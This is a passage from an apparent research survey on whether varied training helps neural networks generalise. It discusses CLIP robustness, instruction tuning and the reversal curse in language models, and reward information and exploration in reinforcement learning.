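Robustness improved sharply with OpenAI's CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images paired with their accompanying text. One network turns the image into a list of numbers and another does the same for the text. Training moves the two lists closer when the image and text belong together and further apart when they don't. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a goldfish" and picks the closest, so it needs no training on ImageNet's labels. CLIP lost about 6 points of accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet test, while most ImageNet networks lose 12.

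CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) therefore tested five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, the choice of images, the text used in training, the phrases used in testing, and the loss that rewards matching images with their text. Taori and colleagues' experiments with parts of ImageNet had already given evidence against the number of images as the cause.

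To test whether language explained CLIP's robustness, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained some networks to match the photographs with this text and others to sort the same photographs into ordinary categories. Networks of both kinds with the same accuracy on the standard test were about equally robust, and none came close to CLIP. Changing the phrases that described the categories at test time, in over a hundred trials, affected accuracy but didn't improve robustness much. Training on ImageNet pictures with contrastive losses, the general type CLIP uses, improved robustness little or not at all.

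Changing the training images did affect robustness. Fang and colleagues used about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, on which CLIP's method is known to produce robust networks. They first trained a network on the photographs without their captions, then taught it the ImageNet categories from 1.7 million images whose captions contained a category name. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the changed tests. A network trained with CLIP's full method on the same collection scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so the network trained with almost no language was about as robust.

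Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more diverse training images. Captions help indirectly, because they let researchers use varied pictures from the web without paying anyone to label them. The experiments are strong evidence that the choice of images matters and that language and the loss function matter little. They are weaker evidence that diversity itself is the cause, because nobody increased it step by step with everything else fixed, as Raventós and colleagues did with their regression tasks. The Flickr photographs could have helped because more of them looked like the test images.

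### Had CLIP seen the test before?

The main objection to the CLIP results is that the test images may resemble CLIP's training data. Sketches are out-of-distribution for a network trained on ImageNet's photographs, but the web contains many sketches, so a network trained on hundreds of millions of web images may never have to extrapolate to them.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, examined this question using LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white sketches, while ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of only 0.04%. Similarity clearly helped, since a CLIP network trained on LAION images got up to 69% of the duplicated sketches right but only 35% of those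 with no close counterpart.

They then removed the familiar images and trained a new network. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every web image that was more similar to the sketch than that one. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images and left a collection no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet network that did equally well on ordinary photographs would get about 14%, so the new network still had an effective robustness of about 31 points.

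Near-copies of the test images therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's success. But as Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge, the deletion left many sketches of other objects in the training data, so the network had still learned from drawings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained one CLIP model on 57 million natural images, with paintings, drawings and other renditions filtered out, and another on the same number of images with renditions included. Without renditions in training, CLIP did much worse on them at every scale tested. Replacing some of the natural images with renditions restored much of the performance.

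The two experiments support something close to Shah's rule about coloured pyramids. A network trained on varied styles handles new drawings, including ones unlike any in its training data. Training on tens of millions of varied photographs doesn't make up for leaving out drawings.

A network might also combine what it has learned separately, and recognise a drawing of a dog after seeing drawings of cats and photographs of dogs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues left this question open. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, studied it in controlled experiments that varied the amount of data, the number of concepts and the share of possible combinations that appeared in training. More varied data improved performance on new combinations, while more data alone did not. Training on more of the combinations led networks to represent a picture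 as a sum of parts, roughly "drawing" plus "dog". Ten styles and a hundred animals make 1,000 combinations but only 110 parts, and Uselis and colleagues prove that a network with this structure can generalise perfectly from a few of the combinations. CLIP and another large pre-trained model, DINO, did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect, which suggests that they have this structure only in part.

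### The cost of rare things

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, raise a different objection, about how often each concept appears in training. They took 4,029 concepts, mostly names of objects, from 27 standard test sets and counted the training images in which each concept appeared in both the picture and the caption. They then compared these counts with the performance of 34 models: ten versions of CLIP and 24 image generators.

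Udandarao and colleagues found that models' performance on a concept rose linearly with the logarithm of its frequency in the training data. If going from 100 to 1,000 appearances adds ten points, going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds another ten. The pattern held after they removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test data, and in models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions. They conclude that success on these tests is not "zero-shot" in any meaningful sense, because the concepts had appeared many times in training.

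They also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. The gap was smaller for larger models, so the drop in accuracy on rare concepts may depend on model size.

Part of that need for examples is unavoidable. However well a network recognises snakes, it can't label one a wormsnake if that name never appeared in its training data. Rare categories may also be harder to tell apart, since one small brown snake looks much like another. The results on synthetic data count somewhat against this second explanation, because the mix of common and rare concepts was different there, but Udandarao and colleagues didn't measure difficulty directly. Their result also concerns a different ability from the sketch tests, and CLIP can be good at one and poor at the other. Theirs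 is about learning what things are called, whereas the sketch tests measure whether a network still recognises a familiar thing when its appearance changes.

The result makes it less likely that collecting more web data will supply the missing variety, because doing so mostly adds more examples of what is already common. More than two-thirds of the concepts had almost negligible frequencies in the training sets, and the same concepts tended to be rare in all of them, even though different groups had collected and cleaned the data in different ways.

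### Video

Generating video is a harder test, because the model has to predict how a scene will change. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, current models have learned regularities that correlate with physics: objects usually fall, liquids flow and solid bodies collide. But nothing in the models guarantees that a video will obey physical laws. The survey leaves open whether a model can learn how the world works from enough video alone, or whether it also needs to act and observe the results.

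*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) describes a more exact test, using an object that swings when its support moves and whose position the researchers can measure in millimetres. They count a law as learned only if the generated motion obeys it in cases absent from training. A video model learned one fairly subtle law by this standard, although the law's terms accounted for only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement in the training videos. But the model failed to produce the swing when it had to start from a single frame. It had learned how the object moves but couldn't infer the object's state from one picture. An overall score for realism would have combined these two abilities.

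### How far the support goes

The vision evidence strongly supports the mildest version of the thesis, that varied training helps networks generalise to new cases from the same source. The source must be almost exactly the same, though, because networks lost considerable accuracy on a new test set carefully built to match ImageNet's original.

Computer vision research gives good evidence that varying a feature in training helps networks generalise to new values that lie among familiar ones, such as a new sketch when training included other sketches. The evidence is partial when the network has to combine familiar parts in a new way, and weak for a style that training left out altogether.

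Vision provides less evidence of generalisation to new tasks. Sun and colleagues' large collection did help with tasks other than classification, raising a standard score for labelling each pixel of a picture from 73.6 to 75.3 and one for locating people's joints from 62.4 to 64.8. But each network first had further training on the new task. CLIP can take on a new list of categories without further training, which is an advance on networks with a fixed list, but it is still matching pictures with words, which is the only task it was trained to do.

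## What have language models shown?

Like CLIP, a language model has a single task in pre-training. It predicts the next token, but the text is so varied that doing this well takes many different abilities. These three sentence openings each need a different one:

- "The keys to the old cabinet" calls for a verb such as "are". The network has to make the verb agree with "keys" and ignore the nearer word "cabinet".
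- "The capital of Australia is" calls for "Canberra", which is a fact.
- "Maria had 17 stamps and bought 25 more, so now she has" calls for "42", which takes addition.

One set of weights has to complete all three, so each sentence places a separate demand on the network. Training scores every prediction with the same loss,

L = −(average of log₂ p),

where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. If p is 1/2, the loss is 1 bit, and if p is 1/8, it is 3 bits.

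In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern sketches how this loss falls as a network gains one ability after another. A network that guesses characters at random has a loss of 8 bits per character. The loss falls to about 5 bits when the network learns how often each letter occurs, to 3 or 4 when it learns which words exist, and to a little under 3 when it learns which words tend to appear together. Sentences start to make sense at about 2 bits, and people reach about 0.7. Gwern argues that removing the last few tenths of a bit takes reasoning, for example to predict that ice cream in a freezer will freeze and not melt.

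However, these hard abilities reduce the loss very little. In Gwern's example, "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a network that always picks "she" does better than one that guesses between "he" and "she", but the advantage averages less than 0.02 bits per character over the whole sentence. His reasons for doubt therefore included the possibility that a network might need more text than exists, or might keep learning more facts during training without learning to reason.

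Some of the tasks that a model learns through next-token prediction appear explicitly in its training text. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson et al., 2021) points out that many websites are just lists of trivia questions with their answers, so a model that learns to predict these pages is training directly on question answering.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

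OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) was trained only to predict text, but it could do some common language tasks, such as summarising. GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as GPT-2. It could also follow directions and learn a new task from a few examples in its input. Learning from examples in this way is called in-context learning, and Raventós and colleagues later studied it with their regression tasks.

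GPT-3 usually did much better at a task when given examples of it than when given only a description. In translating French into English, it scored 21.2 without examples and 39.2 with 64, according to results listed for comparison in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021). The score measures overlap with human translations, and a system built for translation got 45.6. Nobody had trained GPT-3 specifically to translate, although its training text included some languages other than English.

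GPT-3's performance also depended on how people phrased the task. Sanh and colleagues tested whether it could tell if one sentence follows from another, using ten phrasings of the question. It got 58.8% right with the phrasing from OpenAI's paper, and a median of about 53% with the other nine. Random guessing would get about half right.

### What scaling laws measure

The success of GPT-3 drew attention to scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, its data or the computing power used to train it. The one for GPT-3, as *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives it, is

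L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048),

where C is the computing power in petaflop/s-days. (One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second, kept up for a day.) GPT-3 took 3,640 of these, so the formula gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times as much computing power would bring it down to 1.24. This loss is per token and uses natural logarithms, so it isn't comparable with bits per character. It means that the typical probability of the right token, as a geometric average, would rise from about 18% to about 29%.

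Researchers measure this loss on held-out text from the same sources as the training data. A falling loss therefore supports the mildest version of the thesis, that the model can handle new examples of what it trained on, but it doesn't measure success on new tasks. Gwern wrote that he didn't know what abilities a further drop in loss of about 30% would bring, and knew of nobody who did.

### Training on more tasks

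Three groups tested the thesis more directly in 2021 and 2022 by varying the number of tasks in instruction tuning. They took a pre-trained model, trained it further on many language tasks phrased as instructions, such as "Translate this sentence into French", and then tested it on instructions for other tasks.

Wei and colleagues made FLAN by tuning a Google model with 137 billion weights. They sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation or judging whether a review is positive. To test the model on one cluster, they left that whole cluster out of the tuning, and sometimes closely related clusters too. For example, the model they tested on inference (whether one sentence follows from another) was tuned on neither inference nor paraphrasing. Without examples, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

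They then held out three clusters and tuned models on one to seven of the others. Average performance on the held-out clusters rose with each cluster they added except sentiment analysis, and hadn't levelled off at seven. Using up to four datasets from each cluster instead of one also improved performance by almost 10%. But writing ten differently worded instructions for each dataset instead of one made almost no difference.

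Sanh and colleagues ran a similar experiment with T0, a model with 11 billion weights. They held out four kinds of task, including inference and working out what a pronoun refers to. T0 has about a sixteenth as many weights as GPT-3, but matched or beat it on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. The median score rose on all five held-out datasets in the comparison each time the number of training datasets increased, first from 39 to 49 and then to 55. But the added datasets weren't a random sample. They came from the tests used for GPT-3 and from a well-known benchmark, so the kind of training data changed along with the amount.

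The most informative of these experiments used far more tasks. For *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) collected 1,616 tasks, each with a written definition and a few worked examples. They held out 154 tasks in 12 categories and dropped any training task that came from the same dataset as a test task, which left 757 English tasks for training. They scored answers out of 100 by their overlap with a reference answer. Each doubling of the number of training tasks, up to 757, added about the same number of points to the score on unseen tasks.

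Wang and colleagues found that adding more examples of each task stopped improving performance on unseen tasks at only 64 examples per task. Adding more tasks, however, could make up for a smaller model. A model with about 770 million weights scored 48.0 after tuning on all 757 tasks, while one with 3 billion weights scored 48.4 after tuning on 128 tasks.

This is some of the best evidence from language models that varied training improves generalisation, because it separates the effect of variety from the effect of quantity. It also agrees with the vision results, where more photographs from the same source made networks more accurate but not more robust.

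It is less clear what the extra tasks taught the models. Wei and colleagues also tuned their model on only the inputs and outputs of the same tasks, without instructions. That model averaged 37.3 on four held-out clusters, against 55.2 for FLAN. FLAN also improved on the original model in only three of seven tests of common sense and pronouns. Many of these tests asked the model to finish a sentence, so instructions added little. Much of the gain may therefore have come from learning to follow instructions, which let the model use abilities it already had from pre-training.

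Even a language model tuned on hundreds of varied tasks can do poorly when instructions take a form it wasn't trained on. Wang and colleagues tuned models on task definitions, pairs of worked examples, or both. Given only the definition of an unseen task, a model tuned on definitions scored 45.0, one tuned on examples scored 22.4, and one tuned on both scored 42.1.

The groups disagree about how large a model has to be for tuning to help with unseen tasks. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, tuning made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at these tasks, perhaps because learning the training tasks used up their capacity. Sanh and colleagues found that tuning improved a model with 3 billion weights. They suggest this was because their model was pre-trained differently and their instructions were more varied. If they are right about the instructions, variety in wording matters more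 than the FLAN results imply.

### Facts that work in only one direction

Language models can fail at a kind of generalisation that people find trivial. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". They wrote each fact in many different ways, but always with the description before the name. The model then gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description for a name 0.1% of the time.

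The failure also occurred in the other direction. When the model was trained on sentences with the name first and then given a description, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name. Berglund and colleagues tried larger models, more data and extra facts written in both orders, but none of these helped. Yet a model such as GPT-4 can easily reverse a fact that is in its prompt.

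This counts against the stronger versions of the thesis. Ordinary text often gives facts in both orders, so a network could have learned from pre-training that "A is B" makes "B is A" more likely. Varied text evidently didn't teach GPT-3 to apply that rule to new facts.

A possible explanation is that next-token prediction trains the network on a fact only in the order it is written. Training on "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne" rewards the network for producing the name after the description, but not for producing the description after the name. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that in a simplified model, under certain assumptions, training in one direction leaves the weights that would store the reverse fact at exactly zero, so the right answer gets no advantage over the wrong ones.

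*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models struggle to recall facts in the reverse of the order they learned them, even after training on trillions of tokens. This is because a few things come up constantly in text but most come up rarely, and a rare fact may appear in only one order. Training on every text both forwards and backwards, while keeping the words within each name in their normal order, made models much better at reversals.

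Training of this kind may teach the network each fact twice, once in each direction, without teaching it anything more general. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared methods for reducing the reversal problem and found that these work only if training explicitly makes the network predict the missing name. Inside the networks, they found little sign that each fact is stored once and used in both directions, and the evidence fitted two separate entries better.

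*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) found, however, that fine-tuned models can sometimes infer the reverse of a fact when it belongs to a larger structure of knowledge. It also found that models usually generalise more flexibly from information in the prompt than from the same information in fine-tuning data. The difference narrowed when the fine-tuning data also included conclusions that a model had drawn in context.

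Models from 2025 still do worse on reversed questions. In Berglund and colleagues' test with real celebrities, GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but named the celebrity, given the parent, only 33% of the time. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 more recent models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage before it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two of them reversed.

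GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts tested, but couldn't recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. The models answered reversed questions less accurately than direct ones, but picked the right answer from a list equally well for both. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly. These models' errors therefore often come from failing to retrieve facts they have stored.

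### Common and rare

Because a language model learns by prediction, it gets the most practice at whatever is most common in its training text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argues for explaining language models' strengths and weaknesses by the problem they had to solve in training, which is made up of the training task, the text and the network's design. One of its examples is rot-13, a code that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. Models could do this, though not perfectly, which the paper describes as remarkable for systems trained to predict the next word.

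If this account is right, models should do better at common tasks than at rare ones that are just as simple. People on internet forums have long used rot-13, which shifts each letter by 13 places, to hide spoilers, but hardly anyone uses a shift of 12. A model that has learned mostly from examples of rot-13 may be unable to shift letters by 12 places, although a person who can do one can do the other.

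Newer models still show an effect of frequency, at least for facts. Calderon and colleagues found that the most advanced models had stored nearly as many obscure facts as popular ones, with a gap of only a few percentage points. The gap in recall was much larger, often over 25%. This resembles CLIP's trouble with rare concepts, except that here the model usually has the information. The result doesn't settle whether these models have the same difficulty with rare tasks, since following a procedure such as shifting letters is different from recalling a fact.

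### Contamination

A test can also overstate how well a model generalises if the training data contained the questions or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. Wei and colleagues checked for it because their model was pre-trained on more than 2 trillion tokens, many of them from the web. They searched for test questions that shared a run of about 13 words with the training text, then scored the model again on the questions without a match.

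In one reading test, all but 61 of the 9,536 questions had a match, but nearly all the matches were in the passages the model had to read, and none covered both a question and its answer. Removing the questions with matches lowered the score by more than 1% on only two of the datasets that still had more than a few hundred questions afterwards. Wei and colleagues warn that the method flags some harmless matches and that the remaining questions may differ from the original set in other ways.

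A search for shared words can find a copied question, but it can't easily find a reworded one or other examples of the same kind of task. This matters less for the mildest version of the thesis, because researchers can write new questions. The strongest version is about new tasks, so researchers testing it have to show that the training data contained no examples of that kind of task. A model trained on thousands of pages of trivia has been trained in question answering, even if none of the test questions were on those pages.

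Researchers who know what is in a model's training data can check whether it includes the test tasks. Sanh and colleagues checked that their held-out tasks had not leaked into T0's pre-training text. Wang and colleagues could not do the same for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model they used for comparison, because its training data were not public. InstructGPT did well on their tests, but they couldn't tell how many of the tasks were new to it. The same problem affects GPT-5 and other models whose developers don't disclose their data. Questions written after training has ended can't be in the training data, but the model may still have trained on similar tasks. Invented facts, like those about Uriah Hawthorne, are certainly new, but they test only a narrow ability.

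Test material in the pre-training data is less of a problem for the experiments on the number of tasks than for any single score. Wang and colleagues' 3-billion-weight models all started from the same pre-trained network, so those tuned on 128 tasks and those tuned on 757 had already seen the same test material, if any. That material can't by itself explain why more tasks led to better performance. But tuning on more tasks may have helped the models recall what they had already seen, which would explain some of the improvement.

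## How do data and feedback differ in reinforcement learning?

Image classifiers and language models learn from existing data that come with answers. A reinforcement learning agent has to produce its own data by acting, and instead of answers it gets a reward that carries little information about each attempt. Someone also has to build the environments, and on a new level the agent may not know enough to choose the right action. Any of these differences could keep varied training from helping agents generalise the way it helped classifiers.

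### Agents collect their own data

A classifier goes through its whole training set however badly it is doing, but a reinforcement learning agent's data depend on its current policy. An agent that settles early on a mediocre policy therefore mostly collects more examples of that policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) describes a simulated two-legged robot that was rewarded for moving forward and learned to travel on its back. Irpan guesses that its random movements first made it fall forwards, which earned more reward than standing still, and that it then found a flip that earned slightly more. From there, it was easier to learn to shuffle along on its back than to get up and run.

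The robot's poor score showed that something was wrong, but an agent can also master its training level and still lack the experience it needs for a new one, as Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) show in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents moved around a five-by-five grid, receiving a small penalty for each step and a reward at the goal in the top right corner. In training they always started in the top left corner, so the best route ran straight along the top row. In the test they started in the bottom left corner.

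The agents used Q-learning, which estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in square s. Jiang and colleagues kept these estimates in a plain table, without a neural network, so the results can't depend on how well a network generalises. They compared two ways of exploring. One agent took a random action some of the time and otherwise the action with the highest estimate. The other always took the action with the highest value of

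Q(s, a) + c √(log t / N(s, a)),

where t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) is how often the agent has tried that action in that square, and c sets the strength of the bonus. An action the agent has tried once gets ten times the bonus of one it has tried a hundred times.

Both agents quickly learned the best route in training. From the new corner, the agent with the bonus reliably found the best route, while the random explorer did much worse and its results varied a lot from run to run. It had rarely visited the lower part of the grid, so its estimates there were poor. It did best when it acted randomly 90% of the time, but even then it was far behind. The results were similar in a larger grid where the test added a wind that sometimes blew the agent off course.

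Variety in the environment therefore doesn't guarantee variety in the training data. Both agents trained in the same grid, but only one collected data about all of it. Adding a thousand levels may not help much if the agent does the same few things in each.

Jiang and colleagues then tried the idea on Procgen, a set of arcade-style games. An agent that plays from images can't count its visits to every possible image, so they trained several copies of the network's final layers and steered the agent towards actions on which the copies disagreed. Its median score on the full range of levels was almost three times that of the method they had built on. However, two other exploration methods that do well on Atari did worse on Procgen than an agent with no special exploration method. Jiang and colleagues' explanation is that these methods also steer the agent towards uncertainty that no amount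 of data can remove, such as not knowing which level it is in. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that most work on exploration has aimed at higher scores in games where rewards are hard to find, which is a different goal from doing well on new levels.

So the problem looks at least partly fixable, and better exploration isn't the only fix. In the grid, an agent that learned from whole episodes instead of single steps also beat the random explorer, although it didn't match the agent with the bonus. An agent that collects its own data also has an advantage over a network that only imitates an expert, because it makes mistakes in training that the expert never makes and can learn to recover from them. The imitating network gets no such practice, and one small error can lead to another.

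### How much a reward reveals

Suppose a program checks each attempt and reports only whether it passed. If attempts succeed with probability p, the average information in the result is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

The average information from learning whether an attempt succeeded is at most 1 bit, which it reaches when half the attempts succeed. When 1% succeed, it is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits. A success gives 6.64 bits but is rare, and a failure gives only 0.0145 bits because it was almost certain. A hundred such attempts give about 8 bits in total.

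Text gives a network far more information than a right-or-wrong signal does. The scaling law for GPT-3 gives a loss of 1.73 per token in natural logarithms, which is about 2.5 bits. A text of 10,000 tokens therefore carries up to 25,000 bits that the network could not already predict, though some of this is accidental wording that no network could learn to predict. If a language model instead writes 10,000 tokens to solve a problem and learns only whether its answer was right, it gets at most 1 bit. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this comparison in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). He estimates that moving from next-token prediction to reinforcement learning cuts the information a model can learn from an hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

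If a network has to learn one number between 1 and 1,000, a label gives it the number at once, which is about 10 bits of information. An agent that learns only whether each guess was right needs about 500 guesses on average, even if it never repeats one. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post, reports that 60 small training runs on this kind of task fitted the prediction.

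Many reinforcement learning algorithms raise the probability of every action in a successful attempt, including the useless ones, so they have to average over many attempts to separate useful actions from useless ones. In *Just Ask for Generalization*, Eric Jang argues that varied tasks make this problem worse, because the average has to cover the tasks as well. Measuring the success rate on a single task to within two percentage points can take about 2,500 attempts, and Jang imagines a robot with millions of tasks. The algorithm also has to re-estimate the gradient at every training step.

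Jang's rough estimate is that reinforcement learning needs about

H(s₀) × H(a)

times as many episodes as supervised learning to get an equally reliable gradient. H(s₀) is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the starting situations, which include the task, and H(a) is the entropy of the actions. He calls the estimate "hand-wavy", and taken literally it is milder than his conclusion. A thousand equally likely tasks have an entropy of about 10 bits and a million have about 20, so a thousand times as many tasks would only double the number of episodes. He also reports that OpenAI's team for the video game Dota needed millions of examples in each batch to make the noise acceptable. That shows how expensive noise can be, but Dota is a single game, so it says little about how the cost grows with variety.

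A few bits can still change a network's behaviour a great deal. In *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025), John Schulman and colleagues studied LoRA, a method that leaves a model's weights fixed and trains a small add-on instead. For reinforcement learning, even very small add-ons worked as well as training all the weights. The researchers had expected this because the rewards contain so little information. For example, 32 attempts at each of 10,000 problems give at most 320,000 bits, while even the smallest standard add-on for a model with 8 billion weights has about 3 million adjustable numbers. *TinyLoRA*, a method from Meta, got a model to 91% on a set of school maths problems by training just 13 numbers.

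The models in these experiments were all pre-trained and could already do much of what they needed to. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) calls the success of such training a puzzle, because people have used the same arithmetic to argue that reinforcement learning can only bring out behaviour a model already has. An agent with random weights starts without these abilities, so 13 numbers would improve it very little.

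Developers can also get more information out of each attempt. A task that the agent solves half the time gives about twelve times as much information per attempt as one it solves 1% of the time. A graded reward can carry more than 1 bit. In Irpan's example, an agent designed neural networks and received each design's accuracy as its reward. It could learn from an improvement from 70% to 71%, and it needed about 12,800 attempts, where other projects had needed millions. The agent's observations also contain information, and the ALFWorld agent that also learned to predict its environment's responses did better on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

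Ord also uses OpenAI's published results to estimate how much extra computing power this inefficiency requires. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he calculates that using about 10,000 times as much computing power in reinforcement learning brings the same gain as using 100 times as much when the model answers questions. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that this estimate rests on little data and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly.

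Scarce information from reward slows memorising as well as learning general rules, so it doesn't imply that what an agent learns will be narrow. Imagine 200 safes, each with one of 1,000 combinations. Memorising them all takes about 2,000 bits, and so at least about 2,000 pass-or-fail attempts, because each attempt gives at most one bit. If a simple rule links each safe's serial number to its combination, learning the rule might take only 50 bits. Weak feedback slows both memorising and learning the rule, but the rule still takes less information to learn.

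### Someone has to build the environments

Atari games became a standard test because researchers could generate as much play as they liked and use the game's score as the reward. The usual collection of 57 games was also fairly varied. But researchers usually trained a separate network on each game, as Irpan explains, so each network's training lacked that variety.

Agents trained this way could be extremely narrow. Irpan describes an experiment in which pairs of agents learned laser tag by playing each other. An agent played badly when the researchers matched it with an opponent from another run, even though the two runs differed only in their random seed. Each agent had in effect trained against only one kind of opponent.

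Irpan accepted that training across a wide range of environments should in principle fix this, but in 2018 he doubted that reinforcement learning could handle such a range. OpenAI had tried this with Universe, a large collection of environments, but he had heard that it was too difficult for agents to learn much from. Level generators such as Procgen's are an easier way to add variety, but they create new maps with the same rules.

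The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020) argues in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* that even a large supply might not be enough. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) He points out that people repeatedly expected certain games to require general intelligence, but systems that could do nothing else mastered chess, Go and StarCraft. Ngo attributes this to networks getting good at exactly what they receive feedback on. He suggests that environments that readily produce general intelligence may be rare, and calls this the "hard paths hypothesis".

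Ngo's argument depends on the path that training takes. A general agent might earn the highest possible reward in some environment, but training moves the weights in small steps and may reach a narrow solution first and stay there. Ngo thinks this could happen even in an environment made up of many separate tasks, so his argument counts against the thesis that varied training makes networks generalise, as well as against training on single games. He also argues that human evolution doesn't show that an ordinary environment is enough to produce general intelligence, because only beings with general intelligence can ask how it arose, and they will always find that their own environment produced it, however unusual that environment was.

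A commenter on Ngo's post objected that a lack of environments was not holding researchers back. The commenter argued that nobody had failed at Go because they lacked a Go simulator, and that the hardest Atari games would not have become easier if the collection had contained 526 games. Ngo agreed that the case for a bottleneck at that time was much weaker, and said he was mainly thinking about the coming decades. He asked whether researchers would know what to train their agents on if they suddenly had algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times as much computing power. If not, he argued, environments would eventually become the bottleneck.

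Ngo also conceded that GPT-3 had made him think the choice of environment mattered less than he had believed, because predicting text had produced more general abilities than his argument would suggest. But this doesn't carry over easily to agents. Meulemans and colleagues point out that a language model trains on text in the same language that people later use with it, whereas XLand, one of the most varied worlds built for agents, is still far from any real use. People wrote the web for their own reasons, so its variety cost AI developers almost nothing. There is no comparable stock of environments with actions, consequences and rewards.

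Companies have started to build shared collections of reinforcement learning environments. Prime Intellect, for example, runs the Environments Hub, which two of its staff discuss in Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*. Anyone with a fixed budget has to choose between building more environments and training for longer in each. A commenter on the proposal by Meulemans and colleagues asks for a scaling law that would quantify this trade-off, and notes that it is hard even to define how diverse a set of problems is.

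### Acting on an unfamiliar level

Suppose an agent has to leave a room through one of two doors, and a sign shows which one is unlocked. It has trained on 200 levels and can read the sign in all of them. On a new level the sign looks unfamiliar, and the agent is only 60% sure that door A is unlocked.

If the agent always tries door A, it gets out 60% of the time, however many tries it has. If it switches to door B after a failure, it gets out 60% of the time on the first try and always by the second. Suppose the agent loses one point for each wrong try and has ten tries. Always trying door A loses 0.4 × 10 = 4 points on average, and switching loses 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. With a hundred tries, the average losses are 40 and 0.4.

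The two agents would score the same on the training levels, because both read every sign correctly and leave on the first try. So a policy can be the best possible one on every training level and still be very poor on new levels. Many standard algorithms produce the stubborn policy because they assume that the agent can observe everything relevant. Under that assumption, the best action depends only on the current observation, and the doors look the same after a failed try as before it.

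In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) had an agent name items of clothing in pictures. It lost a point for each wrong answer and kept guessing until it was right. A standard algorithm, DQN, learned to name the training pictures, but when it got a new picture wrong, it kept repeating the same answer. The researchers then changed only what the agent did after a mistake. Guessing at random improved its score on new pictures, and so did working down its list of answers from most to least likely. All three versions did equally well in training.

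A reinforcement learning agent acts many times in a row, so how sure it is can change what it should do. An ordinary classifier's best choice is the most likely answer whether it is 60% or 99% sure, because it gets only one guess.

Ghosh and colleagues describe the situation as an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which the agent can't observe everything that determines what will happen. "Epistemic" means that the missing piece is knowledge. The sign in the new room does show the right door, but the agent hasn't learned enough to read it. In the epistemic POMDP, each episode takes place in one of the environments that are consistent with the agent's training, and the agent doesn't know which. Its expected reward on new levels is

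J(π) = E[ J_M(π) | D ],

where π is the policy, D is what the agent could learn from the training levels, M is a possible environment, and J_M(π) is the reward the policy would earn there. The average gives more weight to likelier environments. In the room with two doors, there are two possible environments, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Standard training finds the best policy for one possible environment, whereas generalising well requires the best policy for the average.

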